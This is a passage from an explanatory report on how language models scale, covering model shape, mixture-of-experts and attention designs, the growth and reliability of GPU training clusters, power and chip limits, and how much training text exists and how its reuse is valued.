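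Bigger models also need smaller adjustments. The best learning rate for a small model can make a large one unstable, and training the largest model many times to find the right setting is too expensive. The maximal update parametrisation, or muP, is a set of rules that lets developers tune a narrow model and reuse its settings on a wide one. With the usual optimiser, Adam, each parameter moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, whatever the model's width. But each number in the next layer is a sum with as many terms as the model is wide, and the changes tend to push that sum in the same direction, so the total change grows with the width. muP cancels this by dividing the learning rate for the matrices inside the blocks by the width.

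The learning rates in the table follow a similar pattern, whether or not the developers used muP. The width doubles from Llama 3 8B to 70B and again from 70B to 405B, while the learning rate halves and then nearly halves again. The largest GPT-3 model is 16 times as wide as the smallest and has a tenth of its learning rate. Getting such settings wrong affects more than a single run. Kaplan's team misjudged the best model size partly because its small models were poorly tuned.

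### Depth or width?

Layers and width both add parameters, so a developer has to choose between a deep, narrow model and a shallow, wide one. Kaplan and colleagues compared models of different shapes with the same parameter count. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, the shape of GPT-2. Varying the ratio of width to depth 40-fold changed the loss only slightly, and only models with a single layer or extremely lopsided shapes clearly departed from the trend.

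A 3% difference in loss is small compared with the effect of making a model a thousand times larger, but on Kaplan's own curve, lowering the loss by 3% takes about 50% more parameters. Developers can therefore choose from a wide range of workable shapes, though the choice still matters. OpenAI, for example, chose GPT-3's exact dimensions partly to spread the work evenly over its GPUs.

*Scaling Laws of Decoder-Only Models on the Multilingual Machine Translation Task* (2024) found much the same in a small experiment. Starting from a model with 70 million parameters, the researchers made some versions deeper and others wider. For similar compute, the two changes lowered the loss equally. The wider models ran faster, because a GPU can do the calculations within a layer in parallel but has to run the layers one after another. They also had more parameters, so they needed more memory.

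Kaplan and colleagues suggested that depth might matter so little because a deep transformer acts like a collection of shallower ones, as other researchers had proposed for image networks. In that case, each extra layer would only slightly correct the prediction made by the other layers. *The Depth Delusion* (2026) calculates separate scaling exponents for depth and width, and proposes a critical depth beyond which even a stable model may do worse than a shallower, wider one.

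But these arguments rest mainly on loss, and depth may improve particular abilities more than it improves loss. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which depth had an unusually strong effect on performance after further training on specific tasks. Still, developers have not kept adding layers. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, two open models of 2026, have 61 and 93 layers, fewer than Llama 3 405B had in 2024.

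### Do other designs scale as well?

Besides being faster, transformers make better use of long passages than recurrent networks do. Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, the most successful recurrent type) on the same text as their transformers, also in 1,024-token passages. At equal size, the LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage just as well but fell behind on later ones. An LSTM has to compress all the earlier tokens into a state of fixed length, whereas attention can access any of them directly.

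In a much broader comparison, Tay and colleagues at Google trained more than 100 models of ten designs, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, on the same text for the same number of steps. The standard transformer improved fastest with size, though it was not the best design at every size. The Evolved Transformer, produced by an automated search, roughly matched it among the smallest models, but at the largest size used 12% more compute and had a higher loss, 1.55 against 1.49. A laboratory that compared the two only at small scale could easily choose the design that does worse at large scale.

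In 2017, Hestness and colleagues left open whether a design can change the slope of a scaling law or only shift the line. Tay's slopes differ a good deal between designs, so design can change the slope, but none of the alternatives had a steeper slope than the standard transformer. The comparison may favour the standard transformer somewhat, since all ten designs used a training recipe that Google had developed for transformers. The slopes are also approximate, because each is based on at most five main model sizes.

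Some of the results also test the claim that abilities improve as loss falls. The last column below shows the models' scores on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, after further training on similar tasks.

| Design and size | Parameters | Compute per pass (standard, base = 1) | Loss | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, base | 223 million | 1.0 | 1.75 | 74.0 |
| Standard, large | 738 million | 3.0 | 1.61 | 78.3 |
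| Funnel, extra large | 2.9 billion | 3.5 | 1.61 | 68.0 |
| Switch, base | 2.0 billion | 1.1 | 1.66 | 74.1 |
| Switch, large | 3.9 billion | 2.0 | 1.56 | 75.8 |
| Performer, large | 739 million | 2.9 | 2.16 | 52.4 |

The Funnel Transformer, which shortens the sequence as it moves up the stack, had the same loss as the large standard model but scored ten points lower. ALBERT, whose layers all share one set of parameters, did worse still. As ALBERT grew, its loss fell from 2.36 to 2.20, but its SuperGLUE score dropped from 62.0 to 54.1. Tay's version of ALBERT also shared parameters between the two halves of the model, which may explain part of the failure. Loss is therefore a good guide to ability only among models of similar design. ALBERT's results also suggest that repeating a block scales only if each copy has its own parameters.

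### Mixture of experts

In a standard transformer, every token uses every parameter in the stack, so a model with twice the parameters takes about twice as much computation to run. A mixture of experts can add parameters without a proportional increase in computation, because it replaces the feed-forward layer with many smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them.

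The Chinese company DeepSeek describes its version in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). A typical mixture-of-experts layer in this model has 256 experts to choose from, and it processes a token in these steps:

1. A small component called the router holds a list of numbers for each expert. It multiplies the token's state by each list and squeezes the result to between 0 and 1, which gives every expert a score.
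2. The router picks the eight experts with the highest scores, after a small correction to each score that keeps the load even.
3. The eight experts process the token. The layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the original scores.
4. The layer adds the output of a shared expert network, which handles every token, and then adds the whole sum to the token's state.

The correction prevents a common failure in which the router sends most tokens to a few experts and the others learn little. Earlier designs added a penalty to the loss for using experts unevenly, but a strong penalty makes the model worse at its main task. After each training step, DeepSeek instead slightly lowers the correction for experts that received too many tokens and raises it for those that received too few.

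DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion, about one in 18, are active for any token. Mixtral-8x7B, which the French company Mistral released in 2023, is less sparse. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) reports that 13 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters are active.

A scaling law for mixture-of-experts models has to include both the active and the total parameter count. The Chinchilla equation has only one term for model size, and neither count fits it well. For example, the base version of Switch, a mixture of experts and one of Tay's ten designs, has nine times as many parameters as the standard base model and uses 11% more compute, and its loss is lower by 0.09. Interpolating between the two standard models suggests that a standard model would need about 480 million parameters, roughly double the base model's count, and twice the base model's compute to reach the same loss.

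Switch's base model scored almost the same on the tests as the standard base model, despite having a lower loss, and its large model scored 2.5 points lower than the large standard one. The largest Switch model, with nearly 30 billion parameters, had a higher loss than the next largest, but Tay and colleagues say they scaled it badly and warn against reading much into that result.

Later models suggest that these weaknesses were not permanent. By the 6*ND* rule, with active parameters as *N*, training DeepSeek-V3 on its 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Llama 3 405B, which has no experts, took 3.8 × 10²⁵, almost 12 times as much. DeepSeek reported a score of 59.1% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and Meta reported 51.1% for Llama. Sparse models can compete with dense ones, but this comparison doesn't establish how much the experts contributed, because DeepSeek-V3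 came out five months later, each company ran its own tests, and DeepSeek also trained its model on the output of another model built for reasoning.

### Cheaper attention

Developers have changed the attention layer too, mainly because it needs so much computation and memory for long passages. In GPT-3, some layers compare all the tokens in a passage while others compare only nearby ones. DeepSeek-V3 compares all of them but compresses the keys and values it stores into one short list of numbers per token, which saves memory during generation.

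Linear attention replaces the comparison of every pair of tokens with a running summary of fixed size, so doubling the length of a passage only doubles the work. Performer, an early version, was among the worst-scaling designs in Tay's study. Its loss fell by 2.7% from the base to the large model, compared with 8.4% for the standard transformer. Like the state of an LSTM, a fixed-size summary can't keep every detail of a long text.

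Hybrid models are designed to avoid this drawback by keeping some full-attention layers. In Qwen3-Next, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025, three out of four layers use a form of linear attention and the fourth uses full attention. Most layers then need less computation, while the rest can still retrieve any earlier token exactly. Performer's poor results are only weak evidence about hybrids, because Tay and colleagues tested it without any full-attention layers.

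### Is it still the same block?

Llama 3 is almost literally one block repeated. Meta kept the standard transformer design with small changes, and rejected a mixture of experts to keep training stable. It attributes the improvement over Llama 2 mainly to better and more varied data and to larger training runs. This supports the scaling hypothesis, but it is Meta's own judgement, and Meta did not isolate the effect of each change.

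The phrase "one transformer block" fits DeepSeek-V3 more loosely. DeepSeek says the model is still within the transformer framework. It does alternate attention and feed-forward layers around a residual connection, but both kinds of layer differ from those in the 2017 transformer. In a hybrid such as Qwen3-Next, the repeating unit is a group of four blocks.

Current models are still stacks of a repeated block, and developers still enlarge them by changing a few numbers, which in mixture-of-experts models include the number and size of the experts. But the block itself has kept changing, often so that the same compute supports a larger model or a longer text. The fact that the block can be repeated doesn't settle whether to credit those gains to scale or to ideas, which is the same question as in the dispute over efficiency.

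## What does the growth of GPU clusters show?

Developers train large models on clusters of accelerators, most of them Nvidia GPUs. A reported cluster size may be the number of chips a company has installed at a site, has used for one training run, or plans to buy. These numbers can differ by a factor of ten or more.

### Installed, used and planned

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiles data on about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) extends the record to November 2026. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates the capacity of large sites from satellite images, permits and company statements. The table combines figures from both sources with those that developers published about their own training runs.

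| Date | System | Chips | Power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Summit, Oak Ridge National Laboratory | 27,648 V100s | 13 MW | Installed |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | V100s, number unpublished | Unpublished | One training run |
| 2024 | Llama 3 405B | 16,384 H100s | 27 MW | One training run |
| 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800s | Unpublished | One training run |
| March 2025 | Colossus, xAI | 200,000 H100s and H200s | 300 MW | Installed |
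| May 2026 | Prometheus, Meta | Equal to 760,000 H100s | – | Installed |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | – | 946 MW | Installed |
| November 2026 | New Carlisle, Amazon for Anthropic | – | 1,037 MW | Installed |
| 2028 | Fairwater Wisconsin, Microsoft | – | 2,263 MW | Planned |

Chip counts from different years aren't directly comparable, because an H100 does about eight times as many operations per second as a V100. Analysts therefore often convert counts of other chips into the number of H100s with the same peak speed. The power figures aren't directly comparable either, because Epoch's ranking covers only the computing hardware, while the figures for Llama 3 and Colossus include cooling.

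The size of the largest GPU cluster may reveal little about how much computation is used to train language models. At 40% of their peak speed, 1,000 V100s would need about 70 days to perform GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ training operations. More than a year before OpenAI announced GPT-3, the Summit supercomputer could in principle have performed them in under three days. But Summit's owners had built it for scientific research, and nobody had yet decided to use that much computation on a language model.

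Training runs have used far less computing power than the largest installations could provide. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025 the largest company-owned systems consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed. Meta's run used 16,384 of the 24,000 GPUs in its cluster. A site can also run many jobs at once, and its buildings may not share a network, according to Epoch. The owner of the chips may not be the one using them, and Epoch lists Anthropic as the user of the original Colossus.

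Announced figures are the least informative. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's Stargate programme with Oracle and SoftBank has about 7 GW of planned capacity and a target of 10 GW. The planned capacity is spread across several sites, and the largest Stargate site in Epoch's November ranking, at Abilene in Texas, had 824 MW.

### How fast have clusters grown?

Pilz and colleagues estimate that the performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and early 2025, doubling about every nine months. The number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold a year. Power needs doubled every year, and hardware costs grew 1.9-fold a year. Their dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, but they aimed to include the largest systems.

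More recent growth looks faster. Epoch AI estimates that the record for a single site rose from the equivalent of 80,000 H100s in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026, or 3.3-fold a year. The estimate uses only ten observations, and some sites set the record more than once. When Epoch simulated errors in the data, most of the growth rates fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold. Pilz and colleagues had extrapolated the equivalent of 500,000 H100s for June 2026. Prometheus was well above that, although the two datasets measure performance at different numerical precisions.

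The compute used in the largest training runs grew even faster, by about 4.2-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. This is the product of two trends: the performance of company-owned systems, measured at the best precision each chip offers, grew 3-fold a year, and the longest runs lasted 1.4 times as long each year. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly 70 times as much as GPT-3, and Llama 3 405B used about twice as much as GPT-4. There are no reliable public estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026, so outsiders can't tell whether their training runs have kept pace with the sites.

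### Splitting a model across thousands of chips

Llama 3 405B is far too large for one GPU. At two bytes per parameter, its parameters take up 810 gigabytes, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Even a server with eight H100s couldn't hold them, and training has to store several more numbers for each parameter. Meta therefore divided the work across GPUs in several ways at once, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes.

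Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each block, and Meta spread the pieces over the eight GPUs of one server. These GPUs have to combine their partial results repeatedly within every block before the calculation can continue, so they need the fastest connections.

Pipeline parallelism splits the stack of blocks. Meta divided Llama's 126 blocks into 16 groups on different servers, with each group passing its output to the next. The later groups have nothing to do until the first results arrive. Engineers call this idle time the bubble, and Meta gives its length relative to the working time as

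bubble = (*P* − 1) / (*V* × *M*)

where *P* is the number of groups, *M* is the number of small batches that pass through the pipeline in each step, and *V* is the number of separate segments of the stack that each group holds. With 16 groups, 16 small batches and one segment per group, the idle time would be 94% as long as the working time. Giving each group four shorter segments cuts that to 23%, but the groups then have to pass results on more often.

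Data parallelism runs copies of this arrangement on different text. Meta used 128 copies and combined their calculations after each step, so that every copy's parameters changed in the same way. Multiplying the 8 GPUs per server by the 16 groups and the 128 copies gives the full 16,384 GPUs.

Mixture-of-experts models can also use expert parallelism, which puts different experts on different GPUs. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how DeepSeek spreads V3's 256 experts over 32 GPUs to process a user's prompt and over 144 to generate the answer. In every mixture-of-experts layer, each token's state has to travel to the GPUs that hold its chosen experts, and the results have to return.

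All four methods make chips wait for one another, and the wait grows with distance. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta network that connects several buildings. A message between GPUs in nearby racks takes 7 times as long as one within a rack, a message to another zone of the building takes 15 times as long, and a message to another building takes 30 times as long. Meta therefore keeps tensor parallelism inside a server. It uses data parallelism over the longest distances because the copies of the model exchange results only once per step.

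Adding GPUs also leaves each one with less work between exchanges. Meta processed 16 million tokens per step on both 8,192 and 16,384 GPUs, so doubling the number of copies of the model halved the text each copy handled. The speed of each GPU fell from 430 to 400 trillion operations per second, so twice as many GPUs did about 1.86 times as much work in the same time. Meta could have kept each copy busier by using more text per step, but beyond a certain batch size, further increases speed up learning less and less.

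### The Llama 3 run

An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and Meta's GPUs achieved 38–43% of that. At 40%, the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of the Llama 3 405B run would take

3.8 × 10²⁵ / (16,384 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40) ≈ 5.9 million seconds ≈ 68 days

or 26.7 million GPU-hours. The reported total, which *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites, was 30.84 million, equal to 78 days on all 16,384 GPUs. Interruptions explain much of the difference. Meta says that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time, and at exactly 90% the estimate rises from 68 days to 75. The reported total may also include some work outside the main run.

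Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days, of which it had planned 47. The other 419 came about once every three hours, mostly from failing hardware:

| Cause of unexpected interruption | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35% |
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 72 | 17% |
| Software bug | 54 | 13% |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 8% |
| Unplanned maintenance of a server | 32 | 8% |
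| Other | 78 | 19% |

The percentages here are calculated from the counts. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the 419 interruptions, or 35.3%, but Meta's own table gives 30.1%. All GPU problems, including the smaller categories, caused 268 interruptions, or 64%. Automated systems handled nearly all the failures, and engineers had to intervene substantially only three times.

A single failed GPU can stop the whole run, because every copy of the model waits for the others at each step. All the GPUs then return to the last saved state. A larger cluster has more parts that can fail and takes longer to restart. Meta measured an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs, according to *TrainMover* (2024). Salpekar and colleagues report that a later run on about 32,000 GPUs still spent 95–97% of its time on useful training. They estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure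 every 18 minutes and need about 10 minutes to recover, leaving 44% of the time for training. Tripling the cluster would then increase the useful work by only about 40%.

Their remedy is to let the other copies continue while the copy with the failed chip restarts. The restarted copy fetches the current parameters from its neighbours and contributes nothing to one step, after which its parameters match those of the other copies. In tests with 98,000 GPUs, this reduced the stall to 3 minutes and raised the share of useful time to about 80%. Salpekar and colleagues found no meaningful loss of model quality, but they tested quality on only 256 GPUs and extrapolated the result.

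### Do bigger clusters explain better models?

Cluster purchases are only indirect evidence for the scaling hypothesis, and much of the compute goes to uses other than training new models. According to press reports collected by Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on compute for serving users in 2024, plus $1 billion on research compute whose cost it spread over several years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about $5 billion of compute for research and development that year, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data and basic research.

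Spending on experiments makes it even harder to separate the effects of scale from those of ideas. If a laboratory uses a thousand GPUs to find a better training method and the next model improves, compute contributed to the improvement, but the model's own training run may have been no larger than the previous model's.

Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which investment buys larger systems, these produce more capable models, and the models attract users and further investment. Cluster size and model capability would rise together in such a cycle even if better methods had caused most of the gains, because the revenue would still buy more chips.

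DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known case of a strong model from a small cluster. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 54 days, on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Colossus had a hundred times as many chips. The complete training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek's researchers credit the result to designing the software and hardware together, which they say helps smaller teams compete.

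Training Llama 3 405B took 11 times as many GPU-hours as training DeepSeek-V3, close to the 12-fold difference in operations. Each GPU therefore performed about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per hour in both runs. DeepSeek-V3 took fewer GPU-hours mainly because its mixture-of-experts design required fewer operations.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to predict that training DeepSeek-V3 would take about 2.5 million GPU-hours. This was close to the reported figure, so the paper concluded that DeepSeek had not evaded the scaling laws. But the match only confirms how much compute it takes to train a model of that size and design. It doesn't show whether the model's loss or abilities were what a scaling law would predict.

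The small cluster shows that a company could train a near-frontier model in late 2024 without tens of thousands of chips. It is weaker evidence that the large clusters were unnecessary. Epoch points out that a follower who learns what works from the leading laboratories can reproduce their results at a fraction of the original cost, because most of the cost is in exploration. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* also quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the company's problem but bans on advanced chips were, so he evidently wanted more compute than he had.

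### Lockwood's case against giant supercomputers

Glenn Lockwood designed AI training clusters at Microsoft before moving to the data-storage company VAST. In May 2026, he argued in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026) that the largest clusters had lost their purpose. His main example is a very large model, evidently GPT-4.5, that OpenAI released in February 2025. Microsoft had built a huge new supercomputer for the successor to GPT-4. Within two months of the model's release, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model, and it shut the model down in July.

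Lockwood thinks such models cost too much at every stage. New clusters use chips and network parts that nobody has tested at that scale, so specialists have to watch the run around the clock and diagnose errors they have never seen. Serving the model is expensive too. It cost 15 times as much per token as GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time, and Lockwood infers from this that each copy needed about 120 GPUs instead of eight. OpenAI's first reasoning model, which he believes was trained on a smaller and older cluster, was received much more warmly.

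He attributes the continued construction mostly to sunk cost. Sites take years to build, and Microsoft bought the land for Fairwater Wisconsin in 2023, when GPT-4 had just provided strong evidence for scaling. He still sees some use for giant clusters, because work that takes a month on 10,000 GPUs could take three days on 100,000, and a team would find out much sooner if a run had gone wrong. However, that speedup requires almost perfect scaling, and Meta's GPUs had already lost some speed when it went from 8,000 to 16,000.

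Lockwood's account of the operating problems is valuable because he worked on these systems, but his broader conclusion is less well supported. He calls his picture a mix of fact, extrapolation and editorial opinion, and he inferred the size of the reasoning model's cluster from what the companies had not announced. One disappointing model doesn't show that all larger models would disappoint, especially when its price and hardware may have contributed to its failure.

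The best reply is that laboratories changed how they used additional compute, perhaps only temporarily. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, but it still expects training runs to return to their earlier growth, because companies have kept building data centres and now have more capacity relative to the size of the runs. Sunk cost can explain why a company finishes a site it began in 2023, but it doesn't easily explain new commitments, such as the $50 billion or so that OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Much of that compute may serve users or run experiments, so the spending is better evidence for the value of compute in general than for the value of ever larger pre-training runs. Lockwood could be right about those runs even if every new data centre is fully used.

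### Power, chips and latency

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing 4-fold a year until 2030. That would require a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 5,000 times the size of Llama 3 405B. Epoch judged it feasible if companies were willing to pay, and estimated how large a run each physical constraint would allow:

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
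| Power at one campus, 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites, 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips, equal to 20–400 million H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Text might also run short, but of the physical constraints, power is likely to limit growth first. Epoch expected the run to need about 6 GW, allowing for more efficient chips, lower-precision arithmetic and longer training. Pilz and colleagues extrapolate that the leading system in 2030 would need 9 GW, the output of about nine nuclear reactors, and $200 billion of hardware. Epoch expects the largest site by 2028 to have 2.3 GW. Money alone can't remove the constraint quickly, since a new transmission line in the United States typically takes about ten years.

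The shortage in chip production comes from packaging and memory. When Epoch wrote, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had plenty of capacity for making the processors themselves but much less for packaging them with high-bandwidth memory, and the memory was nearly sold out until 2026.

Training across several sites would draw on more than one local power supply. Google and OpenAI reportedly trained Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4.5 this way, although in 2026 Epoch AI still described linking separate campuses as uncommon. Even on an 11,000-kilometre fibre loop around the United States, copies of the model would need only about 0.11 seconds to synchronise, which would allow 240 million training steps in 300 days. Sending trillions of numbers at every step would require very fast links, but Epoch expects these to be easier to obtain than the power.

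Latency limits training speed in a way that extra chips can't fix, because each training step must pass through every block in order, forwards and then backwards. Epoch estimates that this takes at least 110 millionths of a second per block, even within one server. For Llama 3 405B, with 126 blocks and a schedule of 1.2 million steps, the minimum is less than five hours, in a run that lasted more than two months. The minimum grows with larger models, which have more blocks and need more steps. Even so, the smallest run that Epoch expects latency to rule out is about 15 times larger than the one it considers feasible by 2030.

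## How many tokens are models trained on, and can that number keep growing?

Developers need text as well as chips and power. By the 6*ND* rule, using more compute for pre-training requires a larger model, more tokens, or both. The largest published token counts have risen from 300 billion for GPT-3 to more than 30 trillion.

### Published token counts

| Year | Model | Parameters (active) | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
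|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 2023 | Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 290 | 290 |
| 2024 | Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| 2024 | Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 39 |
| 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion (37 billion) | 14.8 trillion | 22 | 400 |
| 2025 | Qwen3 235B | 235 billion (22 billion) | 36 trillion | 150 | 1,600 |
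| 2025 | SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 11.2 trillion | 3,700 | 3,700 |
| 2025 | Olmo 3 7B | 7 billion | 6.1 trillion | 870 | 870 |
| 2026 | Trinity Large | 400 billion (13 billion) | 17 trillion | 43 | 1,300 |
| 2026 | Nemotron 3 Super | 120 billion (12 billion) | 25 trillion | 210 | 2,100 |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion (13 billion) | 32 trillion | 110 | 2,500 |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | 33 trillion | 21 | 670 |

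Most of these totals come from the developers, including those in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). The table uses Meta's figure for Llama 2, though *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) gives 1.8 trillion. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports the SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 totals, which include mid-training, a shorter stage on selected text that follows the main one. DeepSeek says it trained both V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens, and The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives a separate figure for each.

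The ratio of training tokens to parameters in a mixture-of-experts model depends on whether one counts all the parameters or only the active ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on almost exactly 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla ratio, counting all its parameters, and over 30 times that counting only the active ones.

From GPT-3 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, token counts grew about 2.2-fold a year, but no 2026 model in the table exceeds Qwen3's 36 trillion. This may be because developers are running short of good text, but it may also reflect which developers publish their counts. OpenAI has given no token count for its flagship models since GPT-3, and Anthropic and Google give none for Claude and Gemini. Developers that publish a count may still disclose little about the text itself. DeepSeek names no datasets for V4, according to The Decoder, and its model card describes the sources only as public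 and licensed data.

### Why developers train past the Chinchilla ratio

Chinchilla's ratio doesn't account for the compute needed to use a model after training, which is about 2*N* operations per token for a model with *N* parameters. A company with many users may therefore prefer to train a smaller model on more tokens than the ratio recommends. Researchers call this overtraining, although the model's loss is still falling.

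According to the refitted Chinchilla equation, a model half the size of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla would need about 2.7 times as much text and a third more training compute to match its loss. It would then use 70 billion fewer operations per token, which would offset the extra training compute after roughly 3 trillion tokens of use. A model a quarter of Chinchilla's size would need more than 20 times the text and over five times the compute. Below about 11 or 12 billion parameters, no amount of text would be enough, because the penalty for limited size alone would exceed Chinchilla's whole reducible loss. These figures extrapolate well beyond the runs used to fit the equation, but they show why overtraining requires modest extra compute at first and then far more.

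Small models have a further advantage when a user can ask for several attempts. If attempts are independent and each is right with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. One attempt by a 70-billion-parameter model takes as much compute as eight attempts by a model an eighth of its size. If the small model is right 30% of the time, eight attempts include a right answer 94% of the time.

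Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, built this into a scaling law. They fitted it to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, tested on eight simple tasks. With a fixed budget for both training and answering, the best model was much smaller than Chinchilla's ratio implies and had trained on far more text. Roberts and colleagues then trained such models and confirmed that they did better. The measure favors small models because it counts a success whenever any attempt is right. That suits code that a program can test, but a person who asks for a letter still has to choose the best attempt.

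### How much text is there?

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) estimates the supply of public text written by people. It puts Google's index at about 250 billion web pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token. These figures give about 440 trillion tokens. The paper's simulation, which allows for error in each figure, gives a median of 510 trillion.

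| Source | Median estimate (tokens) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 130 trillion | 100–260 trillion |
| Indexed web | 510 trillion | 130–2,100 trillion |
| Whole web, including pages outside search engines | 3,100 trillion | 1,900–5,200 trillion |
| Images, as equivalent text | 300 trillion | – |
| Video, as equivalent text | 1,350 trillion | – |

Much of this text is poor or duplicated. Based on experiments with filters, Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could use 10–40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without making their models much worse. They also thought that training on the same text more than once could multiply the effective supply by three to five. With both adjustments, they put the effective stock at around 300 trillion tokens. That is about equal to a fifth of the indexed web used three times, so the stock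 of distinct, usable text may be nearer 100 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training run was about a third of that size.

They found that the largest training sets had grown 2.4-fold a year, to about 10 trillion tokens. If that continued, models would use the whole effective stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median estimate of 2028. Heavy overtraining would bring the date somewhat earlier. Training on the whole stock at Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. This is a quarter of the compute that Epoch AI considered physically feasible for a training run by 2030, so on these estimates text would run short before power or chips.

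Such forecasts have changed before. In 2023, other researchers cited the first version of the study for the claim that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. The AI Index Report of 2026 repeats the revised range, according to Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*. But published token counts have fallen below the growth trend used to calculate that range. Growth of 2.4-fold a year from 10 trillion tokens in 2024 would have reached about 58 trillion in 2026, well above any count in the table. If growth resumed at that rate from 33 trillion, it would reach 300 trillion in about two and a half years.

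### Training on the same text again

An epoch is one pass through a body of text. Most early language models trained for a single epoch, and repeating text was the obvious remedy for a shortage. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured how much worse repeated text is than new text for training. They trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens from C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. Some runs used only new text, while others repeated a smaller subset up to 1,500 times.

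Repeating training data a few times did little harm. In one comparison, two models with 8.7 billion parameters each trained on about 178 billion tokens. One used only new text, while the other went through 44 billion tokens four times and had a 0.5% higher loss. The researchers found no difference on practical tasks for up to about four passes through the data.

To describe longer runs, they replaced the number of tokens in the Chinchilla equation with an effective number:

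*D*′ = *U* + *U* × *R*\* × (1 − e^(−*R*/*R*\*))

*U* is the number of distinct tokens, *R* is the number of repeats after the first pass, and *R*\* is a constant that sets how fast their value decays. They estimated *R*\* at about 15, which gives these values:

| Epochs | Tokens processed | Effective tokens | Value of the last epoch, compared with new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 *U* | 1 *U* | 100% |
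| 2 | 2 *U* | 1.97 *U* | 97% |
| 4 | 4 *U* | 3.7 *U* | 85% |
| 8 | 8 *U* | 6.6 *U* | 65% |
| 16 | 16 *U* | 10.5 *U* | 38% |
| 40 | 40 *U* | 14.9 *U* | 8% |

By this equation, repeating a dataset any number of times cannot help a model more than a single pass over 16 times as much new text. In the equation, a repeat can at worst add nothing, but Muennighoff and colleagues saw some models get worse midway through training, including one that trained for 44 epochs.

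Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that such harm is common. They trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs and compared each with models of the same size that had seen only new text. About a quarter of the repeated runs for which they had the comparison ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. They fitted the extra loss, relative to the same amount of new text, as

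extra loss = 0.0203 × *z*^1.07 bits per byte, with *z* = *R* × *N* / *U*

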